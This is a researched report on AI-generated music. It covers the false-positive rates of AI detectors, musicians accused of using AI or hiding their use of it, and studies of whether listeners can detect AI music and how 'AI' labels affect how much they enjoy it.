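In a hypothetical set of exactly one million tracks, the detector flags 385,000 and clears 615,000. The artists deny using AI on 31 percent of the flagged tracks, or 119,350. The calculation assumes that the detector misses no AI tracks, that every wrongly flagged artist denies using AI, and that the denials come from the same group of tracks. If the false-positive rate is 1 percent, the 615,000 cleared tracks are 99 percent of all the human-made ones, so there are about 621,200 human-made tracks, and the detector has wrongly flagged about 6,200 of them.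 The table repeats the calculation for higher rates.

| False-positive rate | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Share of denials that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,200 | 5%, about 1 in 20 |
| 2% | 12,600 | 11%, about 1 in 10 |
| 5% | 32,400 | 27%, more than 1 in 4 |
| 16% | 117,100 | 98%, nearly all |

The newspapers' suspicion would be mostly justified at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but at 5 percent, calling the whole group liars would be unfair to more than 32,000 artists in a single month. If the detector also missed some AI tracks, the honest share of the group would be somewhat lower, because there would be fewer human tracks to flag by mistake.

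SubmitHub says an independent measurement found its detector to be 99.4 percent accurate. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, flagging human music as AI and missing AI music. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI tracks, 99.4 percent accuracy is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 1.2 percent. A rate in that range would place SubmitHub near the top of the table, if the test music resembled what musicians actually submit.

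*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) shows why that condition is important. The researchers tested eleven detectors, though not SubmitHub's, and several were over 99 percent accurate on music from the collections they had trained on. The researchers then tried detectors on 8,672 tracks that people had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. Today's generators didn't exist then, so any track flagged as AI was a mistake. Deezer's published method did best, flagging 5.6 percent. The next best flagged about 20 percent, and most of the others flagged more than 40 percent.

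Liu and colleagues also tested human tracks that a generator had remixed. Deezer's published method missed 36.8 percent of these. One detector caught them all, but it also wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of the old human recordings. A detector that catches more remixes may also wrongly flag more music made without AI.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of Deezer's method that they trained themselves, not the tool that Deezer runs, and they used ten-second excerpts, which are harder to classify than longer ones. Another Deezer statistic suggests that the working tool makes fewer mistakes. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. If each person had 500 tracks and errors fell at random, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would mean that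 99 percent of the collections had a wrongly flagged track. To stay at 57 percent, the rate would have to be below about 0.2 percent. With collections of only 50 tracks, it could be as high as 1.7 percent. This is only a rough check, because Deezer doesn't give the size of the collections and errors may cluster on particular songs. Even a small error rate could also produce a good part of the 57 percent.

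Someone can deny using AI in good faith and still be wrong. A singer who buys a beat may not know that its producer generated the strings with AI, so she would answer "no" even if a detector had correctly flagged the song.

False positives make up a larger share of a detector's flags when AI tracks are rare. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 tracks contain AI audio and the detector has a 1 percent false-positive rate. If it finds all 200 AI tracks, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so a third of its flags are false. If it misses 36.8 percent of the AI tracks, as Deezer's published method did with the remixes, it finds only 126, and 44 percent of its flags are false. In SubmitHub's July data, where AI tracks were more common, the same 1 percent rate would make fewer than 2 percent of the flags false.

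Nobody knows how common generated audio is in hit songs. If it is as common as Young Guru believes it is in sample-based hip-hop, a detector that flagged a hit would usually be right. If it is rare, a journalist who ran a year's hits through a detector and published the flagged songs would falsely accuse many people. Labels reportedly rely on an honor system, and they would face the same uncertainty if they started scanning the music their artists deliver.

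### Musicians who say the detector was wrong

Some musicians have already had to defend themselves against accusations of AI use. According to Herstand, the distributor TuneCore blocked a release by the Ukrainian artist Andriana-Yaroslava Saienko because it believed she had used improperly licensed generative AI tools. She says she did not. Herstand supports TuneCore's decision to refuse generated music but argues that it can't enforce such a policy without a proper appeals process. His account gives no evidence for the accusation or the denial, so it doesn't establish that the detector was wrong.

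TuneCore also flagged music by the metal band Zao, VICE reported, and the band publicly replied that the service "did its job poorly". An anonymous musician gave a more detailed account in *Before subscribing*, on the forum of another distributor, iMusician. The musician says that people wrote, arranged and produced the flagged track, and that TuneCore ignored both the separate stems and a video of the recording. Nobody outside the dispute can check this. But the musician was asking how iMusician handled such cases before paying to join, which would be odd for someone planning to upload generated music unnoticed.

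The distributor Ditto Music does publish what it wants from an artist who appeals. *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* asks for evidence of a real career, such as long-running social media accounts, footage of live performances and press coverage, and evidence of how the artist made the track, such as project files.

A star can provide evidence of a career much more easily than a teenager releasing a first song, but that evidence doesn't show who or what performed on a particular recording. Project files are better evidence, although a folder of stems proves little by itself because Suno's paid plans also export them. A video of the singer at the microphone would be more convincing, but the musician has to film it before anyone makes an accusation.

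## Why do songwriters and producers keep quiet about it?

A musician who has used an AI generator can admit it or say nothing and hope nobody finds out. Rolling Stone attributed the silence to fear of a backlash, and The Decoder relays a cautionary tale about the American singer Teddy Swims.

### What happened to Teddy Swims

Swims, best known for "Lose Control", spoke about AI at the SXSW Sydney conference on 16 October 2025. *Teddy Swims and Manager Luke Conway Speak Out on AI* (McNamara, 2025) quotes his main example. If a producer in Los Angeles wanted to change an "and" to a "but" a week before release, the producer could insert the new word in an AI copy of Swims's voice. Otherwise Swims would have to rent a studio in Sydney and sing the line fifteen times. He had also put four- or five-year-old songs through AI tools, and the new versions convinced him that he had been right to believe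 in the songs.

Swims also used AI to try out new songs. In MusicRadar's *What we’ll do is maybe just take an acoustic*, he describes finishing the melody and lyrics with an acoustic guitar, uploading the result and asking to hear it as a country or rock and roll song. Nashville writers make the same kind of demo. The replaced word goes further because it stays in the released recording, though it lasts only a fraction of a second.

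He said he wasn't "super pumped" about AI "artists", and his manager, Luke Conway, wanted streaming services to pay them less than real artists.

American outlets were still covering the talk six weeks later. MusicRadar, Alston (2025) in *Teddy Swims Says He Uses AI to Make Music*, and The Daily Beast in *Pop Artist Says AI Is 'Beautiful Tool' for Making Music* all wrote that Swims had "admitted" using AI, as if he had confessed. The Daily Beast added that it helped him "especially with penning songs". That sounds like more than he said in MusicRadar, although in McNamara's account he sometimes started from lyrics alone, in which case the tool would have supplied the melody too.

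The Decoder reports that Swims faced "heavy criticism" but doesn't name any critics or mention a cancelled concert or lost contract. His case is good evidence that admitting AI use attracts unwelcome attention, but it isn't evidence about the financial consequences. It could still frighten other musicians, because Swims became the industry's example of what not to say after talking about using AI for demos and to replace one word.

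### Timbaland, Diplo and "Say No To Suno"

Timbaland drew objections in June 2025, when he was promoting TaTa, his AI-generated singer, as the first star of a genre he called "A-pop", for artificial pop. Young Guru pleaded with him on Instagram: "Your voice is powerful and way too important to do anything like this." Days after the announcement, attention turned to a TikTok video in which Timbaland had fed Suno a beat by the producer K Fresh Music and got back a close imitation. He had not asked K Fresh for permission, according to Michigan Public.

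A year later the singer SZA attacked all musicians who support AI, writing on Instagram that nothing they could say would make it acceptable to her. The Atlantic had identified more than 21 million recordings in four datasets used to train AI, and SZA found 238 of her songs when she searched for her name. She also claimed that the producer Diplo owned part of Suno and was trying to train it on the work of Black writers and producers. Stereogum's *SZA Warns AI Is Exploiting Black Artists, Calls Out Diplo* (2026) found no documentation that he had invested in the company.

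Diplo had invited an argument, though not that accusation, by saying on a podcast a few months earlier that creative people needed to use AI or "give up". According to MEAWW's *SZA calls out AI use in music*, he also refused to "candy coat the future". A songwriter who quietly makes demos with Suno is less provocative. But SZA condemned any musician who supports the technology, so a songwriter who admitted paying for a subscription could hardly expect to be spared.

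The "Say No To Suno" letter of February 2026 was directed at the company and did not expose any individual user, but it meant that a songwriter who mentioned Suno was taking a side in a dispute between the company and groups that represent musicians. The singer-songwriter Tift Merritt is co-chair of the Artist Rights Alliance, one of the organisations behind the letter. In an interview carried by WBUR that month, she said that AI companies clearly valued their own intellectual property, while musicians' property "has been consumed in order to replace us".

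### Pride, loyalty, training and contracts

Pride in their craft, as well as fear of the public, may keep songwriters and producers quiet. The Nashville songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay suspected that Suno's singer had performed the song better than the songwriter ever could, and responded, "I'm not ready to give up my voice." A composer who made the album *Music from the Spam Folder* with AI platforms wrote in *I made this (sort of)* (2025) about "feelings of fraudulence". Both still published accounts of what they had done, though embarrassment may keep other people quiet.

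Loyalty to colleagues is a plausible motive for keeping quiet, because some of them are losing work. Rolling Stone reported that studio assistants and the session musicians who used to play on demos were getting fewer and fewer jobs. A songwriter who tells a guitarist that she used Suno on the new demo is also telling him why she didn't hire him. The RealClearBooks songwriter still records demos with a friend, Justin, who is one of Nashville's elite guitarists. Asked whether AI could play Justin's parts better, the songwriter answered, "I'm not sure I want to find out."

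None of this proves that anyone hides AI use to spare a colleague's feelings. But people who disclose it tend to mention the musicians they hired, which is a small clue that this may be a motive. Kid Rock said in October 2026 that Suno had created choir and orchestral passages for his album *Halfway 2 Jesus*, and that he had recorded most of it with Nashville musicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026). He seems to have expected people to ask about the musicians.

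Many musicians resent AI companies for training their generators on existing recordings. Merritt and SZA both object to this, and it is the best documented grievance. But it comes mostly from people who refuse to use generators, so it mainly explains why users expect criticism. Some users share the grievance. The RealClearBooks songwriter worried that each upload trained the software to imitate the songwriter's best work, but kept uploading.

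If songwriters and producers keep quiet mainly because of how the models were trained, licensed models should reduce the secrecy. Suno's licensed models have been available only since September 2026, so it is too early to tell. That same month, McEvoy (2026), in *Guilt-free AI?*, described how music AI companies were talking about ethics and transparency amid a "mounting backlash", so the companies evidently think training matters to their customers.

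Contracts could give writers a more practical reason. Publishing agreements commonly require a songwriter to warrant, or promise, that her songs are original, and she may have to pay if they are not. A writer who took a melody from an AI generator might prefer not to tell her publisher, especially while it is unclear who, if anyone, owns such a melody. This is a reasonable inference, but The Decoder's account mentions no songwriter who gives a warranty as the reason for keeping quiet.

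The closest evidence comes from Timbaland, who let a Rolling Stone reporter watch him use Suno but asked him not to publish the prompts because he feared copyright might not protect them. The rapper Tyga, who used AI on his 2026 album *$tarface*, gave a similar reason for not mentioning it sooner, saying it would be like a magician explaining his tricks (Catlin, 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*). Producers kept quiet about their methods long before AI generators existed. But Tyga also said he knew people would be "mad" at him for talking about it, so professional secrecy was probably not his only reason.

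### What experiments show about admitting AI use

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested whether people are right to expect a penalty for disclosing AI use. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, some of whom learned that a person or company had used AI. In every experiment, those participants trusted the person or company less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results: students trusted a professor who used AI for grading 16 percent less, investors trusted a firm that disclosed AI in its advertisements 18 percent less, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20 percent less.

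Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, so a musician who calls Suno "just a tool" may lose trust too. Participants who knew AI well and used it often also lost trust.

*The transparency dilemma*, a paper by Schilke and Reimann, found that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. In a summary for the University of Arizona, they write that people can admit using AI and risk a backlash, or stay silent and risk a greater loss of trust later. They don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. The paper covers creative work among many other tasks, but they did not test professional musicians.

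*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on AI use in ordinary workplaces, with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and they were right. In one experiment, 1,215 participants read about an imaginary employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI user as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others, according to PsyPost. The penalty persisted when the researchers varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions.

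A further experiment asked participants to hire someone, with money at stake. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier poster on this research, reports that participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate. This could explain why musicians are open with each other and silent in public. A co-writer who uses Suno is unlikely to turn down a session with another user, but a fan who has never used it might think less of both of them. However, frequent AI users in Schilke and Reimann's research also lost trust, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

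These studies concerned office workers, teachers and designers, but newer research has tested music directly. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which all participants heard the same video game soundtrack. They read that either the film composer Hans Zimmer or a student had written it, with or without AI. Participants judged either composer more harshly for using AI, and FIU News reports that Zimmer's reputation did not protect him.

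The real Zimmer could survive a fall in his ratings that might end a student's career. The participants rated a composer after reading a short description and hearing one piece. They didn't decide whether to buy a concert ticket or offer him a film, so their ratings don't measure how much a star or a student has to lose.

For people who write songs for others, reputation within the industry may matter more than the rating of any one song. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire reports three experiments and a field survey comparing people who created something with AI to people who created it with another human. Participants did not reliably rate the work lower, although other researchers have found that listeners engage less with music they believe to be AI-made. But participants thought less of creators who had worked with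 AI and believed those creators had put in less effort. Songwriters normally work with partners, so a writer who replaces a co-writer with Suno makes the substitution McGuire tested.

Disclosure also carries a more direct financial penalty. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found in 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI. Some of these were real payments to gig workers. The reduction depended on how much effort the worker seemed to have made and whether the main idea seemed to be the worker's own. A track producer who charges a flat fee for a demo would therefore have a reason not to mention that Suno made it.

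How people judge AI use also depends on the task. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies in which nearly 4,000 participants in the United Kingdom judged people for using AI on tasks ranging from computer code to love letters and wedding vows. They were harshest about the personal messages, even when the writer was honest about using AI. The studies didn't cover songs, but a love ballad has more in common with a love letter than with computer code. If the result carries over, a singer would be judged more harshly for admitting to AI lyrics than to an AI drum part.

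### When silence pays

A songwriter who keeps quiet about using AI avoids a certain loss but risks a bigger one if she is exposed. She does better on average by keeping quiet if the probability of exposure, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is lower than the loss from disclosure.

As an invented example, suppose that disclosure would cost her 10 percent of her future income. If she says nothing, she has a 5 percent chance of being exposed and losing 40 percent. The average cost of silence is 5 percent of 40 percent, or 2 percent of her income, which is a fifth of the cost of disclosure. If she cares only about money, she should keep quiet, even though exposure would cost her four times as much as disclosure.

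At these costs, disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. A cautious songwriter would disclose at a somewhat lower chance, because one very large loss can do more harm than its average cost implies. Harsher punishment alone wouldn't change the calculation much. Even if exposure cost her everything she would ever earn, a 5 percent chance of it would cost her only 5 percent of those earnings on average.

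Over a career, silence can become the worse choice. Suppose each song carries a separate 5 percent chance of exposure, and that a songwriter permanently loses 40 percent if she is exposed but takes a single loss of 10 percent if she discloses. After five songs, the chance that she has been exposed is about 23 percent, and her expected loss from silence is still slightly smaller than the loss from disclosure. After six songs, the chance is about 26 percent, and disclosing at the start would have been better. But she probably decides one song at a time, and the risk looks small each time.

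The chance of exposure depends on how a songwriter used the AI generator. If a band re-recorded her demo, only people who heard the original could reveal that she used AI. A generated lead vocal is riskier because anyone can examine it. Her co-writers can also ask her to say nothing, because if she announces that the song began in Suno, they share the bad publicity without having agreed to it.

The rapper Fenix Flexin, a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, took this gamble and lost. His single "RUBBERZ" was one of the biggest songs in the United States in the summer of 2026. Its vaguely British new wave singing sounded nothing like his earlier music, and listeners suspected AI. For months he insisted that he had improvised the song in the studio, and he showed a recording session on his computer as evidence.

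The producer Medasin then made a video arguing that the vocals came from Treblo, software that turns lyrics into singing. When Flexin published the song's stems, Medasin replied that they looked like the output of a program that splits a finished track into four parts, with Flexin's real voice layered underneath. In August Flexin acknowledged using AI. He said he had only denied using it in "the recording process", and that he hadn't known what the app was until the song was mixed.

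Rolling Stone's witnesses did not provide a named example like this one, with an established performer, a hit and a denial. It is unclear how much the exposure hurt Flexin. Catlin's article mocks him, but "RUBBERZ" had become a summer hit while people were already accusing him, and no figures show that he lost listeners afterwards. If other musicians conclude that a career can survive even getting caught, the case will encourage them to keep quiet.

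### Why silence doesn't give users away

In theory, songwriters and producers should find it hard to keep quiet about using AI. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers can reveal the truth about their goods even by saying nothing.

In a hypothetical case, four singers each release a song, and the shares of AI-generated sound in the songs are 0, 20, 60 and 100 percent. Listeners prefer less generated sound and know that each singer knows her own figure. If no one discloses, listeners assume the average, 45 percent, for every song, so the singer at 0 percent gains by disclosing. The average for the other three is 60 percent, so the singer at 20 percent discloses too. The average for the last two is 80 percent, so the singer at 60 percent also discloses. Listeners can then infer that the remaining song is fully generated, even if its singer says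 nothing.

The argument only works if listeners can check the claims. If they can't, the singer of the fully generated song will also claim 0 percent. Listeners then have no reason to believe anyone who says it, so the honest singer gains nothing by speaking and the chain never starts. Music is roughly in this position today, because even a good detector can't establish that a song was made without a generator.

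For example, Ye, formerly Kanye West, made most of the early versions of his album *BULLY* with AI and compared the technology to sampling. When he announced the version for streaming services, he emphasised that it contained "NO AI", according to Complex's *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music*. He evidently thought the claim would help the album, but most listeners had no way to check it, and Flexin's denials had sounded just as firm.

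Listeners believe musicians who admit to using AI, because hardly anyone would falsely confess to using Suno. They have reason to doubt a denial, since musicians benefit from being believed when they say they didn't use it. Honest non-users can make their denials more credible by filming their sessions. If many did so, musicians without a film would begin to look suspicious, including a singer who has never used AI but doesn't want to be filmed while she writes about her divorce. *Personal information disclosure under competition for benefits* (Ackfeld and Güth, 2023) discusses how this kind of competition puts pressure on people who value their privacy more than others do.

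### Is the silence lifting?

Suno CEO Mikey Shulman told The Hollywood Reporter in the spring of 2026 that people were "starting to be a little more comfortable being public and upfront about their use" of AI, according to Black Enterprise's *Suno CEO Reveals How ‘Comfortable’ The Music Industry Is Becoming*, though he conceded that this wasn't true of everyone. Shulman benefits if musicians believe this, and Rolling Stone was reporting widespread secrecy at about the same time. The two accounts can both be right if open use had become more common but was still rare.

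Named examples are better evidence for his view than his own word. Jack Tempchin was so open about *Magic Mirror* that the music commentator Bob Lefsetz first asked him whether he was joking. Tempchin even benefited from being open, since Suno chose one of his songs for a remix contest and more than 4,000 people made their own versions. In July the country singer Joe Nichols told the story of his Suno demo, although Saving Country Music noted that the story worried some people about how far AI had spread into country songwriting.

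Hip-hop has more open users than that. Dr. Dre told The New York Times that he was using AI to see what it would do with music he had just made. RZA of the Wu-Tang Clan said that AI demos had let him record with a live orchestra in one day instead of spending ten to twelve days getting the music right, when an orchestra can cost $60,000 a day. Complex collected the views of 26 hip-hop and R&B artists in August 2026 and classified eleven as positive, eight as negative and seven as conflicted. Its editors chose the artists, some of the quotations date from 2023, and an artist who is positive about AI doesn't necessarily use it. Gunna approves of AI but said he was not "hands-on with it". Still, the list includes several stars of the kind Ari Herstand had challenged to speak.

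The hostility has continued. When Tyga said that AI had helped him make guitar solos and 1980s synthesiser sounds, the rapper Doja Cat answered with a crude insult. Jack Antonoff called people who make AI music "bad actors". McEvoy was still describing a growing backlash in September, and Kid Rock was defending his choir in October. More musicians are talking about AI, but they are doing so under attack, and some, like Flexin, spoke only after others had exposed them.

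Nobody has repeated the same survey of professionals over time, so the evidence for a trend comes from individual cases. The people in those cases also differ from the songwriters in Rolling Stone's report. Dre, RZA, Tempchin and Kid Rock made their names decades ago and, unlike a writer in her twenties, don't have to persuade a publisher that they are worth an advance.

They also admit only to limited uses of AI. Tyga says the writing and all the vocals are his own. Kid Rock says Suno helped him realise his ideas without writing the songs, and Tempchin doesn't use it to write either. This is a sensible defence if Kim and colleagues are right that people penalise AI users less when the main idea seems to be the user's own. A songwriter who got her melody from a generator can't use this defence, because the melody is what she is selling.

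## Can listeners tell, and do they care once they know?

A songwriter who hides her use of an AI generator assumes that listeners won't notice it and would mind if they knew. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but nearly always with fully generated tracks and unknown composers.

### The 97 percent figure

The best-known result comes from Deezer, which commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Wendel reports that participants listened to three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and that 97 percent couldn't tell the difference. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer has an interest in this result because it developed an AI detector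 and promotes itself as a service that labels AI-generated music.

The 97 percent includes everyone who misjudged even one of the three clips, as O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Many people who can hear a difference would fail under this rule. A listener who is right about each clip 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent (0.8³) chance of getting all three right, so she fails almost half the time. A listener who tosses a coin for each clip fails 87.5 percent of the time.

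Deezer's participants therefore did worse than if they had guessed at random, and an inability to hear any difference wouldn't explain that. Probably at least one clip misled most of them. Suppose 70 percent of people judged each of two clips correctly, but only 6 percent judged the third correctly. If the judgements were independent, about 3 percent of people would get all three clips right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.06), as in the survey, even though 49 percent of all individual judgements would be correct. Deezer's announcement doesn't give results for each clip, so the real pattern may have been different.

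O'Brien played the same clips to ten people. Only one got all three right. Together they gave 13 correct answers out of 30 (43 percent), while guessing at random would give about 15. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and wrongly guessed it was real.

In the MIT Media Lab study *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) played 152 people two pairs of instrumental tracks, each with one track by Suno and one by a human composer. One group had to say which was which. For the upbeat pair, 57 percent were right. For the calm pair, only 14 percent were right, and 80 percent thought the human track was AI-generated. The human composer had used digital instruments, which may have confused them. These listeners seem to have heard a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion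 from it, because their errors would not have leaned so heavily one way if they had heard none.

### Suno songs from Reddit

A more careful Brazilian study, *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), used AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The researchers paired these with songs by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. Each participant heard two random pairs and two pairs matched for similar sound. A fifth pair, used to check that participants were paying attention, combined the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with an AI song that opened with a statement that it wasn't human. Of 653 participants, the researchers kept the 308 who recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs.

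When participants picked one song in a random pair as the AI song, they were right 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. These percentages leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, and if those answers count as failures, people found it only 34 percent of the time.

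Similar pairs may be easier because a listener can compare two voices singing the same kind of song, whereas a metal track and a pop ballad differ in many ways unrelated to AI. But the random pairs used only five AI songs and the similar pairs ten, so a few unusually obvious songs could have produced much of the gap. When Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being easier than others, the evidence for an effect of similarity became weak (p = 0.0999, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

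People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music services. Listeners were also right more often when they commented on the vocals, the sound or the production. This fits the case of "RUBBERZ", in which the vocals revealed Fenix Flexin's use of AI. Fans of a well-known singer can compare a new recording with years of earlier ones, an advantage that nobody in these experiments had. That would help them much less in detecting a generated bass line.

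Listeners' accuracy also depends on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), people who heard 25-second clips recognised 82 percent of songs from one version of Suno as AI-generated, but only 23 percent from one version of Udio. The researchers noticed that Suno's vocals often sounded synthetic or mechanical. Suno has since replaced its models several times, and Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* points out that a more advanced one was already available when the Reddit study appeared. None of these tests used the models Suno released in September 2026, and if the vocals now sound more natural, listeners have lost one of their most useful clues.

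All these tests also used fully generated tracks. Listeners have far less to go on when only a soul loop under a rapper or one backing vocal in a chorus is generated, and they have nothing to go on when a band has re-recorded a generated demo. Most listeners would probably not notice the kinds of AI use that Rolling Stone's sources described.

### What listeners say they mind

In November and December 2025, the entertainment data company Luminate asked 1,420 American listeners aged 13 and over how they felt about particular uses of generative AI in the music they listen to. The table shows the results, published in *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026). Each number is the percentage of people who were comfortable with a use minus the percentage who were uncomfortable.

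| What AI creates | All | Gen Alpha and Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentals | −13 | −12 | −5 | −12 | −22 |
| Lyrics | −19 | −18 | −9 | −16 | −32 |
| A new song, composed by AI | −22 | −21 | −12 | −21 | −32 |
| A new song, performed by an AI voice | −25 | −23 | −15 | −25 | −34 |
| A new song in a human artist's style | −27 | −27 | −14 | −29 | −39 |

For every use of AI, more listeners were uncomfortable than comfortable, but more than a quarter were indifferent. Listeners minded AI-generated instrumentals least, with 29 percent comfortable, 30 percent indifferent and 42 percent uncomfortable. Most listeners therefore either accept a producer generating a backing track or don't care.

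Listeners minded an AI voice slightly more than AI lyrics. Musicians who talk openly about using AI, such as Jack Tempchin, tend to stress that they wrote the song themselves. That defence may persuade other songwriters more than the public, who seem to care at least as much about who sings a song as about who wrote it.

Young listeners quickly became less comfortable with AI in music. In May 2025 the youngest group, Gen Alpha and Gen Z, was on balance comfortable with AI instrumentals (+6) and only slightly uncomfortable with songs in a human artist's style (−6). By November these scores had fallen by 18 and 21 points. Each age group had only about 350 people, so a change of less than roughly 12 points could easily be chance. The youngest group's scores fell by more than that for every use of AI, but Millennials' and Boomers' scores did not.

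In May 2026, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reported from the same data that listeners liked AI music "less and less". Newer figures suggest the decline did not continue. In the November survey, people who would be less interested in music if they knew AI had produced it outnumbered those who would be more interested by 20 percentage points. In Luminate's next report, in July 2026, the gap was 10 points, with 38 percent less interested and 28 percent more interested, according to Interspace Music's *Luminate Study*. Each survey included about 1,750 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

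The July report also divided young people into narrower age groups. Those aged 13 to 17 were on balance more interested in AI-made music, by 19 points. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) describes a severe split between them and people aged 18 to 24, and the over-55s were the most negative. The earlier survey had grouped teenagers with people in their twenties, so its average for the young probably combined two groups with different views.

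This split may explain why another survey found young people so hostile. The music marketing company MAX surveyed 14,000 people and reported that 35 percent of Gen Z would stop liking a song they enjoy if they found out that AI had made it. A fan who learns about a songwriter's hidden AI use is in a similar situation, but the survey question was about songs made by AI, and a songwriter may use it for much less.

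People respond more favorably when surveys ask about AI as an aid. Bain's *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star*, based on a May 2025 survey of 3,500 Americans who listen to music weekly, found that most were open to artists using AI as a creative tool, for example to develop an early idea or improve the sound of a voice. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) likewise reports the greatest discomfort when AI generates everything or replaces a human performance. Part of the difference between the two companies' results may come from the wording. Bain asked about artists using a tool, while Luminate asked how people feel about AI creating the instrumentals, and both descriptions could fit the same recording session.

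In Deezer's survey, 80 percent of people wanted clear labels on music that is 100 percent AI-generated, and 52 percent felt uncomfortable about being unable to recognise it. Among people who use streaming services, 40 percent said they would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening, and 66 percent said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. These add up to 106 percent, so at least 6 percent said both. Respondents were guessing what they would do, and some evidently hadn't decided.

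### The same music under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by playing everyone the same music and changing only what they say about its origin. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews older studies and reports that their results conflict. In 2016, Pasquier and colleagues found no significant bias against string quartets composed by a computer. In 2023, Shank and colleagues found that people liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but the label made no difference to ratings of electronic music, perhaps because listeners expected it to sound artificial.

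Recent studies have found that labeling pop music as AI-made reduces people's enjoyment while they listen only a little or not at all. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment by Chia, Hartanto and Tong with 64 university students in Singapore. The students heard excerpts from eight pop songs, all made with Suno, but the researchers told them that humans had composed four of them. The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for the songs labeled as AI. The label didn't make them less willing to hear a song again or buy it. However, 64 students are too few to rule out a small negative effect, and each excerpt lasted only 30 seconds.

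In Edelblum and Poe's *Liking Without Endorsing* (2026), people expected to enjoy AI music less but changed their minds once they heard it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88 percent preferred human-made music when asked in general. Within 60 seconds of listening, they rated the same AI-generated song as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human. This did not happen with poetry, perhaps because a song produces an emotional response so quickly.

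But the participants remained 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the AI music, and more reluctant to replay or share it. Poe thinks people like the songs but "don't want to be seen liking it". That would explain why they hesitate to share a song, though it's less obvious why anyone would be embarrassed to replay one alone. For a songwriter, it matters a great deal whether people who like a song will also replay and share it, because a hit depends on both.

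In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) varied whether pop and electronic dance songs were made by AI or humans, and whether listeners were told. On average, people said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. When told that a song was AI-generated, they were less interested in hearing it again and would pay less for it. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues using only electronic dance music, disclosure didn't lower people's ratings, with or without vocals.

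Neither Stammer and colleagues nor Shank found that listeners penalized electronic music when they thought AI had made it, so the genre probably matters. Stammer and colleagues also cite a 2022 study that found bias against AI music among Irish folk musicians, whose music depends heavily on tradition. Country fans might react more like the folk musicians than like dance fans, but none of these experiments tested country music.

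The label can also affect which of two tracks people choose. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri labelled the tracks correctly for some participants and swapped the labels for others. Of those who knew the calm Suno track was by AI, 41 percent preferred it to the human one, compared with 72 percent of those who believed it was human. For the upbeat pair, the figures were 37 and 50 percent. The labels did not significantly affect which track people thought conveyed the intended mood better. The study used only four tracks, and the overall effect of swapping the labels was only just statistically significant.

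AI labels may also make music less meaningful to people. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played 300 Americans eight piano pieces, four by classical composers and four by AI, and labeled each "Human" or "AI" regardless of who had composed it. Participants imagined a story for 57 percent of the pieces labeled human and 50 percent of those labeled AI. They also rated their stories as less engaging if they thought AI had composed the music, at 3.23 against 3.42 on a six-point scale. The difference is real but small, about a sixth of the usual spread between ratings. Unlike in the pop results, the AI label also lowered ratings of qualities such as how enjoyable and moving the pieces were.

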